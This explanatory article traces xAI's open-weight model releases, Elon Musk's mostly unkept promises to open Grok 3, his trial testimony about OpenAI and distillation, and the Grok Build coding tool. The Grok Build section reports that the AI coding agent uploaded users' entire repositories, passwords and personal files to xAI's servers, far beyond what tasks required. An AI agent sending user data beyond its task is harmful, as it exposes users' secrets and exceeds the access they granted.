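Grok 2.5 was the more useful release for most people. It works as a chatbot without further training, whereas Grok-1 users first had to fine-tune a 314-billion-parameter model. Grok 2.5 can also handle much longer texts, since its configuration allows 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, compared with 8,192 for Grok-1. Although Grok-1 is older, it is better suited to developers who want to train a chatbot from a model that hasn't already been trained for chat.

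Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 need similar hardware. Willison estimated that Grok-1 would need 320 GB of graphics memory, somewhat more than Grok 2.5 needs when each parameter is stored in one byte. But Grok 2.5 does more computation, because it uses 115 billion parameters for each token, compared with about 80 billion for Grok-1.

xAI documented neither model well. The README file in xAI's *grok-1* repository is only 462 bytes, a few lines of text. Still, the company stated Grok-1's size in its announcement, while users had to work out Grok 2.5's from the files. Like Grok 2.5, Grok-1 falls short of the OSI's Open Source AI Definition, but its license was at least an open-source one, so Musk had a much better claim to the term in 2024 than in 2025.

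### What Musk promised

| Date | What Musk said xAI would open | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grok | "This week" | Base model released that week |
| February 2025 | Grok 2 | Probably within a few months | Weights released after six months |
| 6 August 2025 | Grok 2 | The following week | Weights released about a week late |
| 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 | In about six months | Not kept |
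| February 2026 | Grok 3 | No date | No sign of it by December 2026 |
| April 2026 | Advanced versions of Grok | No date | No sign of it by December 2026 |
| July 2026 | The code of Grok Build, a programming tool | After a security audit | Released about a day later |

Three of Musk's promises about models were specific enough to check against dates, one from March 2024 and two from August 2025. xAI met the first, missed the second by days and has not met the third. The other promises about models were statements of intention or forecasts qualified with "probably".

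At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI's general policy was to open the previous version of Grok "when the next version is fully out", as quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3 claiming it is ‘smartest AI on Earth’*. For Grok 2, that meant waiting until Grok 3 was "mature and stable". Musk had reportedly described a similar practice in October 2024, using Grok-1 as the example.

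Grok-1 fits the policy. xAI released it 11 days before announcing its successor, Grok-1.5, which was sooner than the policy required. xAI replaced Grok-1.5 with Grok-2 in August 2024 but never released Grok-1.5's weights. By the time Musk called this a general approach, xAI had followed it once and skipped it once. He could argue that Grok-1.5 was only an update, not a separate version, but that would leave Grok-1 as the only example of the approach.

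xAI released the Grok 2 weights later than the policy suggested. It began selling developers access to Grok 3 in April 2025, a sign that the model was fairly stable, and introduced Grok 4 on 9 July. By then Grok 2 was two versions behind and still closed. On 6 August Musk finally promised the weights for a specific week, and they arrived six days after that week ended, a delay that did little harm.

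The license mattered more than the delay. None of Musk's reported promises about models named a license, but the term "open source" does imply something about it. Someone who took Musk at his word in February 2025, with Grok-1 as the only precedent, could reasonably have expected Apache 2.0 again. Musk had promised to open-source Grok 2, but xAI released the weights late and with a training ban, so the promise was kept only in part.

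### Has xAI released Grok 3?

Musk said on 23 August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in "about" six months, which pointed to late February 2026. Some of the press made this sound stricter. Jiang, for example, reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Grok 3 would follow "within the next six months".

In early February 2026, someone on X asked Musk whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". His answer only repeated the August pledge, this time without a date, though TechBriefly reported that it "fulfills" the pledge.

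xAI does not appear to have released the weights by 5 December 2026, so there is no license to examine either. The systems-analysis.ru chronology, which runs to July 2026, lists Grok 3 as proprietary and its number of parameters as undisclosed. In November, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appealed for Grok to be opened fully. His company hosts the weights of both Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, so he would have been among the first to know of a third release.

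By then, the promise was more than nine months overdue. Grok 3 had been in public use for over 21 months, nearly five times as long as Grok-1 had been when xAI released its weights.

Fear of losing sales is a weak explanation for the delay. On 15 May 2026, xAI retired Grok 3 from its developer platform and began redirecting requests for it to Grok 4.3. *xAI models*, a list of which xAI models are still on sale, also shows it as retired. Free copies of Grok 3 would therefore take little business from xAI. The company may worry that the weights would reveal methods it still uses in newer models, or it may have had more urgent work. Either reason would be understandable, but Musk knew of both when he gave the six-month timeline.

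Grok 3's retirement also makes its weights more valuable to outsiders. Researchers who want to compare it with its successors, or repeat an experiment that used it, can no longer pay xAI for access.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk has long criticized OpenAI, which he co-founded, for the same kind of secrecy. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its GPT-3 model, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open". In his first lawsuit against the company, in February 2024, he accused it of becoming in effect a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. Morris (2025) called him a "longtime defender of open-source AI" in a Fortune headline two weeks before the Grok 2.5 release.

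The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The main question was whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a business, but openness came up repeatedly. In his opening statement, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

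Savitt returned to the subject while cross-examining Musk on 30 April, bringing up an old email exchange in which someone had suggested that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, and Musk had replied "yup". Savitt then asked whether xAI had made advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, also reported that Musk testified xAI had not open-sourced its most current models.

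Musk gave that answer under oath, about two months after Grok 3 was due, but it is one of his vaguest promises. He did not say which versions he meant, when xAI would release them or on what terms, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

Musk also testified that AI could end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of the hands of people who want to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

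xAI's behavior weakens Musk's broader complaint about closed AI. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had been offering its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 for almost nine months, while the newest model xAI had opened dated from 2024 and had a license that banned using it to train other models. This does not bear on Musk's legal claim, which was that he had given money to OpenAI as a charity and it then abandoned its purpose.

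### Training Grok on a rival's answers

Savitt also asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own models on their answers. Musk replied that AI companies generally did this. Savitt asked if that meant yes, and Musk said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own*. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far, but noted that distillation is common in the industry, though less and less accepted.

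The Grok 2.5 license prohibits other developers from training their own models on Grok's answers, which Musk admitted xAI had partly done with OpenAI's. That makes it hard for xAI to argue that the practice is wrong in principle. It could still argue that the ban is an ordinary business term, and that every company would prefer to train on its rivals' answers without letting them train on its own.

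By "partly", Musk could have meant a large share of xAI's training data or a small experiment, and he didn't name the Grok models involved. So his answer is not evidence that Grok 2.5 itself learned from ChatGPT.

### Grok Build and other software

xAI has been much quicker to open its software than its models. In late January 2026 it published the code of the Grok-powered algorithm that selects posts for X users' feeds. In July it did the same with Grok Build, a program that lets a Grok model read and edit code on a user's computer.

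The second release came after security researchers found that Grok Build was uploading users' entire code repositories, including passwords and keys, to xAI's cloud storage. In one test, the program sent 5.1 GB for a task that required 192 KB, according to *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. One user who had started the program in their home directory reported that it uploaded their documents, photos and password database.

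On 14 July, Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data and to open the code after a security audit. xAI released the code under Apache 2.0 by the next day, as Willison (2026) reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. He counted 844,530 lines. xAI can't have audited that much code very thoroughly in that time unless it had started earlier.

The release let outsiders check some of xAI's assurances. Willison found that xAI had disabled the code for uploading files but not removed it. Huxiu warned that xAI could in theory switch the uploads back on from its own servers without updating the program. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it deleted the data.

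Willison also found that xAI had adapted tools from other companies' coding programs, including OpenAI's Codex. Those programs' licenses allow this, and xAI appeared to have followed them. xAI was using OpenAI's code to build a competing product, a kind of reuse that xAI's Grok 2.5 license prohibits for models.

Grok Build is the best evidence that Musk acts on his support for open source. xAI kept the promise almost immediately, used a standard license and let users connect the program to models from other developers. But xAI released only the program around the model, and Grok 4.5, the default model at the time, stayed closed. A model is far more expensive to develop than a coding tool and much harder for a competitor to copy without the files, so xAI gave up less by releasing Grok Build than it would by releasing Grok 3.

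Musk also expressed support for open-weight models that July and promised to open X's whole codebase, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. xAI would first review the code for security flaws, and it invited outside reviewers to confirm that the published version matched the one running on its servers, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. That check would address a common complaint about corporate releases, that the public code differs from what the company uses. Musk said the release would follow the review but did not set a date.
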